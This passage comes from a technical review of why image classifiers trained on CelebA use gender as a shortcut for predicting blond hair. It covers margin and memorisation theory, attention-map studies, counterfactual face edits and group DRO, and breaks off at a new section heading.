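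With the normally distributed hair scores used earlier, knowing gender saves about 0.03 bits per picture, or about 300 bits for 10,000 pictures and 5,000 bits for the full training set. Adding gender would be worthwhile if describing it took fewer bits than it saved. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe complicated rules, because the network has already learned some of the structure they need. A pretrained network might therefore adopt gender with less data.

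Their experiments did not include CelebA. One way to test the prediction would be to train networks on random CelebA subsets of different sizes and compare how much changing the apparent gender affects their answers. Under the description-length account, this effect should grow with the size of the subset, whereas the influence of a simple shortcut should shrink.

### A direct test on CelebA

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) comes closest to testing on CelebA itself whether a shortcut is easier to learn. It also uses the neural tangent kernel, a theory in which any set of labels breaks down into patterns that the network learns at different speeds. The error on a pattern with speed λ shrinks over time t as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. If the network learns one pattern ten times as fast as another, the faster pattern's error has fallen by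 65% by the time the slower one's has fallen by 10%.

Lim and colleagues define the *availability* of a label as how closely it matches the patterns a network learns fastest. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on hair colour, examined its test predictions, and settled on "blond and a woman" as a simple description of what it had learned. This label matched the network's predictions better than the true label did, and it also had higher availability. They conclude that the network learned the easier label.

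The first of these findings adds little to the benchmark results. The label "blond and a woman" differs from the true label only for blond men, so the network's predictions match it better than they match the true label whenever the network misclassifies more than half of blond men. Lim and colleagues also chose "blond and a woman" because it matched the predictions.

The difference in availability is more informative, but it rests on very few pictures. Availability was measured on 500 randomly chosen training pictures. The labels "blond" and "blond and a woman" differ only for blond men, and a sample of that size contains about four of them. The comparison also does not measure how easy gender is to learn, because "blond and a woman" still requires the network to recognise blond hair.

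Lim and colleagues also used a smaller two-layer network to map which parts of the picture the patterns learned fastest depended on. On CelebA these were mainly the edges of the face and the background, not the hair. This suggests that such a network may not learn hair first, but a face's outline and background are at most indirect signs of gender.

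## Theory of why a perfect fit still fails on the rare group

After fifty passes through CelebA, a network can classify nearly every blond man in the training set correctly and still misclassify most of those in the test set. Many settings of the weights would fit the training set this well, and some of them would also classify new blond men correctly. The theories in this section are possible explanations for why training doesn't end at one of those settings.

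Most explanations of this failure start from a property of linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, training it on the usual loss gradually turns it towards the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. This classifier also has the smallest *weight norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Training therefore tends towards the perfect fit that needs the smallest weights, even if another would do better on new data.

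### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that the cheapest perfect fit can be to use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the rest. In their linear model, the label y and the bias attribute a are each +1 or −1, and every example has three kinds of input:

core feature: y + noise of variance σ²(core)

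shortcut: a + noise of variance σ²(spurious)

N further inputs that are pure noise

The noise inputs carry no information about the label, but when there are many of them, each training example has an almost unique noise pattern. The model can correct its prediction on one example by adding weight in the direction of that example's pattern, which leaves its other predictions almost unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising the example. It doesn't improve predictions on new examples, and it increases the weight norm.

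Suppose 10 of 1,000 training examples conflict with the shortcut. The shortcut has no noise, and the core feature has a noise variance of 1. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 10 exceptions. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise at least about 160 examples, because noise puts the core feature on the wrong side in about 16% of them. If the noise patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, the smallest possible squared norms are about 41 with the shortcut and 463 with the core feature.

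Sagawa and colleagues prove that the squared norm grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, but with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. Their theorem also covers models that use both. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, the shortcut has very little noise, and there are enough noise inputs, the model misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group.

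#### Network size on CelebA

To test the effect of model size on CelebA, the researchers trained ResNet-10 networks of different widths. They compared ordinary training with *reweighting*, which divides each picture's loss by its group's share of the training set so that all four groups count equally. They also tried discarding pictures until every group had as few as the blond men group.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy, narrowest network | Worst-group accuracy, wide networks |
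|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | below 50% | below 50% |
| Reweighted | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Equal-sized groups | not given | 84.9% |

Making networks wider clearly hurt performance on the worst group only when training used reweighting. With ordinary training, networks of every width did badly on that group. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes the harm from width as a finding about ordinary training, but the finding comes from the reweighted networks.

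The theory explains why reweighting stops changing the result once a linear model can fit every training example. The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how much weight each one has. Discarding examples, however, can move the boundary. The network with 84.9% worst-group accuracy used only 3.4% of the training pictures.

In simulations, larger models did worse on the rare groups only when the exceptions were few enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the core feature. Replacing the shortcut with noise removed this effect. But Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature is not necessarily noisier than the shortcut in real data.

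### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, drop that assumption. They study tasks where the core feature alone always gives the right answer, and find two reasons a linear classifier may still use the shortcut.

#### Geometric skew

A *geometric skew* arises when the conflicting examples are easier to separate than the aligned ones. Let c be the core feature and s the shortcut. In the positive class, suppose the aligned example nearest the boundary is at c = 1, s = 2, and the nearest conflicting example is at c = 4, s = −2. The negative class is the mirror image.

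| Rule | Score, aligned | Score, conflicting | Weight norm | Distance from boundary to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4c + 0.3s | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Both rules classify every training example correctly, but the second has twice the margin and is the maximum-margin classifier. On a new conflicting example at c = 1, this classifier gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which has the wrong sign. If the training set had contained a conflicting example at c = 1, the maximum-margin rule would have been c alone.

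Small groups tend to lack such borderline examples. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weight norm needed to separate handwritten digits rises with the number of training images, perhaps because a larger sample includes more difficult ones. Let R be the norm needed to separate the exceptions by the core feature, divided by the norm needed to separate the whole training set in the same way. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, they prove that

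1 − 2√R ≤ weight on the shortcut ≤ 1/R − 1

The weight on the shortcut must be at least about 1 when the exceptions are much easier to separate than the whole set (R close to 0), and close to 0 when they are just as hard to separate (R close to 1).

#### Statistical skew

A *statistical skew* matters because training stops before the classifier reaches the maximum margin. Suppose features c and s are each +1 or −1, c always equals the label, and s equals it in 90% of examples. The maximum-margin classifier ignores s, but the first training steps increase the weight on s 0.8 times as fast as the weight on c. Later corrections get smaller as the loss shrinks.

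For an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual loss here, the weight on the shortcut settles at ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1. The weight on the core feature keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The shortcut's weight is 17% of the core feature's after a training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) of 1,000, and still 8% after 1,000,000. The classifier gets all these examples right, but the shortcut could determine the prediction on an example with a weaker core feature.

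To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with an aligned shortcut and one with a conflicting shortcut, then repeated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. Repeating an image does not move the maximum-margin boundary, so this adds a statistical skew but no geometric one. Networks trained with the repeated images were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, on digits and on CIFAR-10 objects.

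### Large margins and uniform margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a positive weight on the shortcut is not enough to make a classifier fail. They prove a stronger result, in which the shortcut outweighs a core feature that is always right, so the classifier gets at most half of new exceptions right.

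In the linear task, the inputs are the label itself (the core feature), a shortcut multiplied by a factor B, and random noise. When B is large, a model can use the shortcut with a small weight. Suppose B is 10 and there are 10,000 noise inputs and 20,000 training examples, 10 of which are exceptions to the shortcut. Using the core feature alone takes weights with a squared norm of 1. Using the shortcut and memorising the 10 exceptions takes only about 0.02, because each example's noise vector is about 100 units long and a tiny weight along it is enough to correct the answer.

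This model has fewer weights than training examples, so the failure does not require an oversized model. In an experiment with 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, the classifier fitted the training set perfectly but got only about 30% of new exceptions right.

#### Losses that control the margin

Puli and colleagues attribute this failure to the preference for large margins. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as margins grow, and it allows some examples to have far larger margins than others. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. They prove that in their task, when examples outnumber inputs, any classifier with equal margins across the training set must ignore both the shortcut and the noise.

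Puli and colleagues therefore propose four losses that discourage margins from growing too large. One follows the usual loss up to a chosen margin u and then reverses, so that a margin of u + 1 has the same loss as one of u − 1. Another is spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to counter gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues show that the assumptions behind the starvation argument do not hold in their linear task. The penalty still works there, they argue, because it makes margins more equal.

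The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA, averaged over two runs. For the last column, the researchers chose the settings by accuracy averaged over the two hair classes, without using group labels.

| Loss | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Usual, with large margins damped | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| Usual, reversed above a chosen margin | 81.1% | 76.7% |
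| Usual, with logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 74.2% |
| Usual, with squared penalty (spectral decoupling) | 81.4% | 70.3% |

All four losses beat the usual one, but this is only moderate evidence for the theory. Puli and colleagues tuned the new losses separately for the blond and non-blond classes, so part of the gain may come from making the networks more likely to predict "blond", as it may have in the earlier test of spectral decoupling.

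The baseline of 72.8% is far above the 41.1% in the 2019 group DRO paper. Ordinary training gained more than 20 points from changes to the learning rate and weight penalty alone. The best network had a training loss of about 0.4 in both the shortcut group and the exceptions, so it was far from a confident fit. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and a strong penalty together keep margins from growing. A strong penalty alone did not raise worst-group accuracy in the 2019 experiments.

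### Regularisation

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) derive how a penalty on the squared weights affects reliance on a spurious feature. To measure reliance, they keep an example's spurious feature, replace its core feature with one from an unrelated example, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. For a picture of a boat, this means keeping the blue background and swapping in a truck. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

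A model with two inputs shows the main effect. Suppose the label equals the core feature, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If τ is the effective strength of the penalty, the covariance is

0.81τ / ((1 + τ)² − 0.81)

| Penalty τ | Covariance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.07 |

With no penalty on the squared weights, the model puts all its weight on the core feature. A moderate penalty moves some weight to the correlated spurious feature, because two smaller weights have a lower sum of squares than one large weight with the same total. A very strong penalty shrinks every output, including the part that comes from the spurious feature.

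Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where increasing the penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. Choosing the penalty by average performance therefore leaves the model with some reliance on that feature.

*Random-feature* models pass the inputs through a large layer of fixed random weights and train only the output weights. A very wide one behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even when it is trained without one. The size of this penalty depends on the type of neuron and shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the number of input dimensions, but it does not disappear as the model gets wider. A large model can therefore learn a spurious correlation that plain linear regression would ignore.

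The experiments used artificial data, coloured digits, and pictures of boats and trucks. The theory concerns regression with squared error, so it does not predict a particular accuracy on CelebA.

### Evidence that networks memorise exceptions

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers with and without noise inputs. The classifier without noise inputs learned the shortcut first, then switched to the core feature because it had no other way to fit the exceptions. When noise inputs were available, the classifier used them to memorise the exceptions and kept the shortcut.

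They also looked for memorisation in Waterbirds by estimating how much a network's prediction for each training picture depended on including that picture in training. The dependence was greater for birds on unusual backgrounds. A remedy based on this idea gives more weight to pictures that a network gets wrong when it has not trained on them. On CelebA, it reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training. Extra weight on rare groups can help for other reasons too, so the Waterbirds measurement is more direct evidence of memorisation than the CelebA result.

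*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few parts of a network are responsible for much of this memorisation. Switching off up to three channels of a ResNet-50 changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on the rare Waterbirds groups, but by only about 2 points on the common ones. However, the network's training accuracy on the two rare groups was only 47.8% and 69.6%, so the experiment does not show how a network fits them perfectly.

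*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) finds that common and rare examples can still be told apart at the end of training, when a network's loss is near zero on both. Using this distinction to rebalance Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with true group labels. This is consistent with the idea that networks fit exceptions differently from other examples.

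### Larger networks are not always worse

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained networks of many sizes in the ordinary way until they fitted the training data almost completely. On CelebA, size made no significant difference to worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, larger pretrained networks did better, with worst-group error about 18% lower for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-18. Networks trained from scratch got neither better nor worse with size.

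In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks generally performed better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. On CelebA, repeating blond pictures or giving them more weight helped at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the blond men, whose pictures the network sees very often. Discarding non-blond pictures worked better.

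These results contradict any general claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts. They are compatible with the theory, under which a model able to memorise exceptions may, but does not have to, rely more on shortcuts. Even small modern networks can fit all of CelebA, so making them larger may not change much. Better pretrained features may also make the core feature easier to use.

### How well the theories fit CelebA

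In all of these theories, a model can fit the exceptions without learning the core feature. The theories differ on whether the core feature must be noisy for this to happen, and CelebA does not clearly match either version. Puli and colleagues treat hair colour as fully determining the label, although they also found label noise in the dataset.

The proofs also assume far fewer exceptions to the correlation than CelebA has. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem allows at most 0.05%, and Puli and colleagues' theorem allows less than 10%. In CelebA, 45% of the images are exceptions, and nearly all of these show non-blond women.

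This weakens the geometric argument in particular. Suppose that blond women, non-blond women and non-blond men include pictures close to the boundary, but blond men do not. Gender cannot help separate blond women from non-blond women, so the rule needs the full weight on hair anyway. In the two-feature example above, the maximum-margin rule would then ignore gender. With thousands of features, using gender might still reduce the total weight needed, because it accounts for 66,874 non-blond men at once and leaves only 1,387 blond men to fit another way.

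The argument about noisy features is easier to apply to CelebA. Under the normally distributed hair scores assumed earlier, the best rule that ignores gender misclassifies about 9,800 training pictures, which a network would have to memorise for a perfect fit. The best rule that uses gender misclassifies about 8,400, although the number of blond men among them rises from about 370 to 800. A network that used this second rule and memorised its errors would reach 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy on new blond men would stay at the rule's 43%, close to the 41.1% measured after fifty passes.

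CelebA may also differ from these models in what a network memorises, which the models treat as independent noise. The training set has many pictures of each person, so a network could fit many of the blond men by learning to recognise their faces. One test would be to hold back some pictures of these men from training. If the network classified them much better than pictures of blond men who weren't in the training set, it would be relying partly on identity.

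## Attention maps and edited faces

Researchers cannot tell from group accuracies whether a classifier relies on gender or struggles with men's shorter hair, so they also study which parts of a picture affect its prediction. Some make heat maps of the regions the network relies on, while others edit a face and check whether the predicted hair colour changes.

### Comparing heat maps

Serianni and colleagues based their metric, Attention-IoU, on a standard way of making heat maps called Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of an image network divides the picture into a coarse grid, which has 7 by 7 cells for a ResNet-50 at the usual input size. The layer has many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Let A_k(c) be the response of channel k in cell c. Let w_k be the channel's average gradient, meaning how much the network's output would change if the channel responded slightly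 more strongly. The heat map is

M(c) = Σ w_k × A_k(c), summed over all channels k

Serianni and colleagues take the gradient of the output's absolute value, so the map includes regions that support "not blond" as well as those that support "blond". To compare two maps, they divide each by its total, so that its cells add up to 1. If P and Q are the resulting maps, the score is

Σ P(c) × Q(c) / Σ ((P(c) + Q(c)) / 2)²

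Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0, but quite different maps can still score highly. Suppose one map puts 60% of its weight on the hair, 20% on the eyes and 20% on the mouth, and another puts 20%, 40% and 40% on the same regions. The score is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82. Scores are therefore most useful when compared with one another.

As a check, the researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, the overlap between the heat map and the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. These are relative declines of 42% and 74%, though the paper describes them as proportionally almost the same.

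### Blond hair and wavy hair

For CelebA, Serianni and colleagues trained twenty ResNet-50 networks on part of a set of 30,000 high-resolution pictures. The networks predicted all forty attributes, including Male, whereas a network in the standard hair-colour task is never given the Male label. The table compares each attribute's heat map with the one for Male. The correlations are between the networks' predictions and are given as absolute values.

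| Attribute | Correlation with Male | Overlap with the Male map |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Blond Hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Wavy Hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Black Hair | not given | 0.63 |

Blond hair and wavy hair occupy the same part of the picture and correlate about equally with Male, but the attention map for blond hair is closer to the one for Male. The difference of 0.07 is large compared with the standard deviations across networks (0.02 and 0.03) and arises mainly around the eyes and nose. The Male map is strongest at the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, so a hair-colour network that relies on the eye region may be detecting gender there.

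The map for lipstick covers the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, in nearly the same proportions as the map for Male. For moustaches, the overlap was 0.94 on pictures without the Male label but 0.82 to 0.84 on pictures with it. The networks apparently use gender to rule out moustaches on women, much as gender mainly helps to rule out "blond" for men in the hair-colour task.

A heat map shows where the useful information is, but not whether it consists of colour, shape or texture. Two attributes, such as Eyeglasses and Male, can therefore have similar maps without depending on each other. Serianni and colleagues trained separate networks to recognise Male, some only on people with glasses and others only on people without. The networks trained on people with glasses relied on the mouth instead of the eyes. The researchers conclude that glasses hide signs of gender in the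 same part of the face, and that the high overlap between the maps does not come from a bias.

A network could also have a good reason to rely on the eye region for blond hair, because eyebrow colour is evidence of hair colour, though not of waves. But eyebrows should be just as informative about black hair, which has the lowest overlap of all forty attributes, and this counts against the explanation.

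### Changing the correlation between blond hair and gender

If the networks rely on the eye region because gender predicts hair colour, weakening that correlation in the training data should reduce the overlap with the Male map. Serianni and colleagues tested this by leaving out different numbers of pictures from each of the four groups. They varied the correlation between Blond Hair and Male from −0.5 to −0.1, and did the same for Wavy Hair. An optimisation program kept the group sizes as close as possible to the originals, and every version of the training set was the same size. The researchers then trained new networks and measured the overlap on the validation set.

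As the correlation weakened, the overlap shrank for wavy hair but did not change significantly for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a stronger correlation always goes with a greater overlap and 0 if there is no tendency either way. They report values of 0.007 for blond hair and 0.785 for wavy hair in their text, but 0.073 and 0.778 in the accompanying figure. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.785 means that 89% of pairs of results are in the expected order, while 0.007 and 0.073 correspond to 50% and 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

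The researchers infer that an unlabelled *confounder*, a third attribute linked to both blond hair and gender, may cause the overlap. They suggest that this might make remedies based on rebalancing the groups work less well.

However, few attributes could play this role, because a confounder that survives resampling has to differ between blond and non-blond people of the same gender. Resampling changes how many pictures come from each group, but not what the pictures within a group look like. If hair length depended only on gender, for example, blond women would have hair as long as other women's. Weakening the link between blond hair and gender would then weaken the link between blond hair and long hair by the same proportion, and the overlap should still have shrunk.

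The experiment also did not completely remove the correlation, and it measured the overlap of heat maps, not accuracy on blond men. A network could rely less on gender after resampling and still use the eye region for another reason. The result is good evidence that the correlation alone does not explain the heat map, but weaker evidence about what causes the errors.

### Candidates for the confounder

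Hair length is an obvious candidate, because it correlates with gender and CelebA has no label for it. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) had to use wavy hair as the nearest substitute when explaining a gender classifier with CelebA's labels.

Gender classifiers may also rely on how much hair is visible. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) describes DebiAN, a method that uses a second network to search for biases nobody has labelled. This network divides pictures with the same correct answer into two groups, so that the classifier's average confidence in that answer differs as much as possible between them. When the researchers applied DebiAN to a gender classifier, the second network separated pictures of the same woman by how much of her hair was visible. The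 classifier was less confident that she was a woman when her hairstyle, her pose or an object hid more of her hair.

This finding concerns a gender classifier. On the hair-colour task, DebiAN raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 52.9% by giving more weight to the group with lower confidence, but this improvement does not show which cue the second network had found.

Hats and baldness vary within each gender, as a confounder must. CelebA labels a bald man "not blond", and a hat can hide hair that would otherwise be labelled blond. In both cases, a network that answers "not blond" matches the labels, but it may learn to associate covered or missing hair with men. Wavy hair could also contribute, since Park and He found that it tends to occur with blond hair and makeup.

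### Testing hair length with artificial faces

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested how hair length affects two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a more balanced dataset. They generated 1,000 matched sets of faces. Each set contained eight versions of a face, covering every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders.

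Both classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair, while hair length made almost no difference for men. Skin tone had no consistent effect when hair length was held constant. On real photographs of members of parliament, the same classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. An earlier study had found the same pattern in commercial systems. But hardly any light-skinned women in those photographs had short hair, so comparing groups could not separate the effect of skin tone from that of hair length. In CelebA, gender and hair length may be similarly hard to separate.

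The generator makes each face from a list of numbers, and moving the numbers in a certain direction changes a certain attribute. At first, changing one attribute could also change another. For example, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine. The researchers corrected this by making each attribute's direction parallel to the boundaries for the other attributes, so that moving along it would not cross them. They also asked five people to judge each attribute of each picture, and used these judgements as the correct answers instead of the generator's settings. In one example, the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the annotators saw a man. Removing unrealistic and ambiguous faces left 5,713 of the original 8,000.

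*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to systems that judge whether two pictures show the same person. The study used 48,000 pairs of artificial faces and 555,000 human judgements.

### When an edit changes too much

Unwanted changes matter even more when the classifier predicts hair colour. If a generator makes a man look like a woman and also lightens his hair, the classifier could be correct to change its answer to "blond".

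*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of a smile detector on edited faces. The researchers trained a generator on CelebA and found directions in its latent space that corresponded to labels such as Heavy Makeup and Young. They moved faces along these directions and recorded how often the detector's prediction changed. The detector was right on 89.3% of real pictures, but adding makeup or making a face look younger changed some of its predictions, even though the mouth looked nearly the same. Adding or removing makeup sometimes also changed the hair's colour or length, or the beard. These unintended changes did little harm to the smile test, but they would invalidate a similar test of a hair-colour classifier.

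Denton and colleagues tried to limit such side effects by balancing the Smiling and Male labels when they computed the other directions. They chose not to edit Male itself. They argue that such an edit would only change features that differ between pictures with and without that label, and that presenting it as a change of gender would reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way.

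Newer generators also reproduce the correlations in their training data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator trained on CelebA that left a woman's face unchanged instead of adding a beard, because bearded women are so rare in the dataset. When used to change the Male attribute, it kept the hair length and removed the makeup. A classifier might therefore seem insensitive to an edit because the generator barely made it.

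Editing only the face in a real photograph avoids some of these problems but can create a mismatch with the body and clothes. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) checked for this by comparing edits that kept the original person's gender with edits that changed it. Differences between the genders remained even among the edits that kept it. The paper's editing instructions allowed the hairstyle to change, so they would need adapting for a test of hair colour.

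### Changing the hair and measuring gender

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, let the hair-colour classifier determine the edit. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it, first turns the picture into a code z. The method then shifts the code in the direction that most reduces the classifier's output for "blond", f(blond):

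z′ = z − λ × (gradient of f(blond) with respect to z)

It increases λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. The edited picture has lost whatever the classifier treated as evidence of blond hair. If this includes signs of femininity, a separate classifier for Male should now give a higher output. The researchers measure this as

relative change = (change in the Male output) / (change in the blond output)

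On 1,024 test pictures, the average relative change was −0.052 for ordinary training and 0.025 for group DRO. With ordinary training, a drop of 0.6 in the blond output therefore raised the Male output by only about 0.03. The equivalent figure for Waterbirds, using a classifier for water backgrounds, was 0.35. In a separate comparison on the hair-colour task, the relative change was −0.081 without a fairness remedy and −0.039 with one.

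These results suggest that gender is a small part of what the network treats as blond hair, but the method may miss some of it because increases on some pictures can cancel out decreases on others in the average. The Male classifier may also use hair colour, in which case its output could rise just because the hair got darker. The difference between ordinary training and group DRO is more informative than either value alone.

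As a control, Cohen and colleagues compared each edited picture with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original, so that blurring from the autoencoder would not count as an effect of the edit. As a second control, they built a smile classifier with a known bias by adding 30% of an eyebrow classifier's output. In their example, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, so the method can detect a shortcut.

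### Changing gender and measuring hair colour

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on the hair-colour task in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They used a *diffusion model*, a type of image generator, to edit 720 CelebA test pictures according to written instructions such as "turn the woman into a man". They took 180 pictures from each group, using every picture of a blond man in the test set.

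Five people then checked the edits against a list of features such as facial hair, jawline, brow ridge and hairline. They tolerated changes in makeup because the model tended to remove it from women. Only 230 pairs got at least three of the five votes. Edits failed for 80% of the pictures of men and 57% of the pictures of women, so about two-thirds of the remaining pairs started from a picture of a woman. Five other people found that the apparent gender had changed correctly in 96.5% of these pairs, and that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% on average.

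Jung and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks with these pairs and measured the violation of equalised odds on the original test set. For ordinary training, this violation is almost certainly the gap in accuracy between blond women and blond men. They also edited the hair length in 160 pictures, 40 from each group, by painting hair or background onto them and using a second diffusion model to make the results look realistic.

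| Training | Answers changed by editing gender | Answers changed by editing hair length | Violation of equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| Penalty for changing the answer | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

With ordinary training, editing a face's apparent gender changed the predicted hair colour in about one pair in ten. A few of these changes may be correct because the edit also altered the hair, and others may come from flaws in the edited pictures. Even so, this test gives better evidence than group accuracies do that the network uses facial signs of gender.

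The effect looks too small to explain the whole gap between blond women and blond men. If facial features alone caused the 47-point gap, the edit should have changed the answer for about 47% of the blond pictures. It changed at most 21%, assuming half of the surviving pairs show blond hair, as in the original selection. The comparison is rough, because the surviving pairs may contain fewer blond people and the edits may leave some signs of gender in place.

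#### The role of hair length

For the second row of the table, training penalised a network for responding differently to a picture and its edited version. The network became much less sensitive to the gender edit, but the gap did not shrink; the increase from 47.1 to 51.0 points is within the variation between runs. The network also became more sensitive to hair length, which fits the earlier finding that a network prevented from using one shortcut can rely more on another.

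Jung and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If changing a person's apparent gender never changes a classifier's prediction, any remaining gap between the genders is no larger than the effect of some third attribute that correlates with gender but is not caused by it. Suppose a classifier does not use the face but detects blond hair 85% of the time when it is long and 45% when it is short. If all the women had long hair and all the men short hair, the gap would be 40 points, even though editing the face would never change a prediction. The proof assumes that, apart from the third attribute, blond hair looks the same on men and women.

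The method in the last row trains a new network to match an ordinary network's internal response, averaged over the original and edited pictures. This reduced sensitivity to both edits and shrank the gap to 13.2 points, while average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%. The smaller gap is consistent with hair length playing a role, but the method may have changed the network in other ways.

To look for other candidates, the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could identify various attributes from the internal features of the network trained with the penalty. It was right 73% of the time for hats, 68% for a fringe and 65% for hair length, but only 51% for pale skin. The features therefore contained information about the first three, though this does not prove that the network used it to predict hair colour.

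Even the effect of the hair-length edit has two possible explanations. The network may treat long hair as a sign that someone is a woman, or hair colour may be easier to classify when more hair is visible. Testing the edit on images of dark-haired people could help separate the two. Lengthening their hair should make the network more likely to answer "blond" if it treats long hair as a sign of gender, but less likely if the amount of visible hair is what matters.

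## Retraining experiments and what they show about the cause

Most remedies for spurious correlations change one part of training without changing the images or the type of network, so they also serve as experiments on what causes the errors. For example, if changing only the loss function raises accuracy on blond men, the original errors cannot all come from the images.

### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a network with weights θ, group DRO looks for the θ that minimises

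max over g of L_g(θ)

Switching abruptly to the worst group at every step can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a share q_g of the total weight and adjust the shares gradually. Each training step has two parts:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g), followed by rescaling so that the shares add up to 1

θ ← θ − learning rate × Σ q_g × (gradient of L_g)

Suppose each group starts with a quarter of the weight, η is 0.5, and the losses are 0.15 for non-blond women, 0.05 for non-blond men, 0.5 for blond women and 1.5 for blond men. The update multiplies the blond men's share by e^0.75, or about 2.1, and the non-blond men's share by only 1.03. After rescaling, the four shares are 20%, 19%, 23% and 38%, in the same order. Blond men then have about 45 times as much influence on the network as in ordinary training.

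The table compares group DRO with ordinary training under the same three regimes as before.

| Regime | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, worst group in training | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty passes, usual penalty | 41.1% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 85.1% | 91.8% |

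With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference. A network that fits every training picture has almost no loss left to reduce in any of the four groups, so the shares stop changing. The strong penalty did not help on its own either. Using both raised the number of blond men classified correctly from 74 to 156 out of 180.

Small groups are easier to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.027 for blond men and 0.004 for non-blond women. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, a difference of two pictures.

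These results rule out the possibility that the original errors occurred because most blond men were mislabelled or their hair was too hard to see. If that were true, no change to the loss could have brought accuracy on them close to 90%.

### Two changes at once

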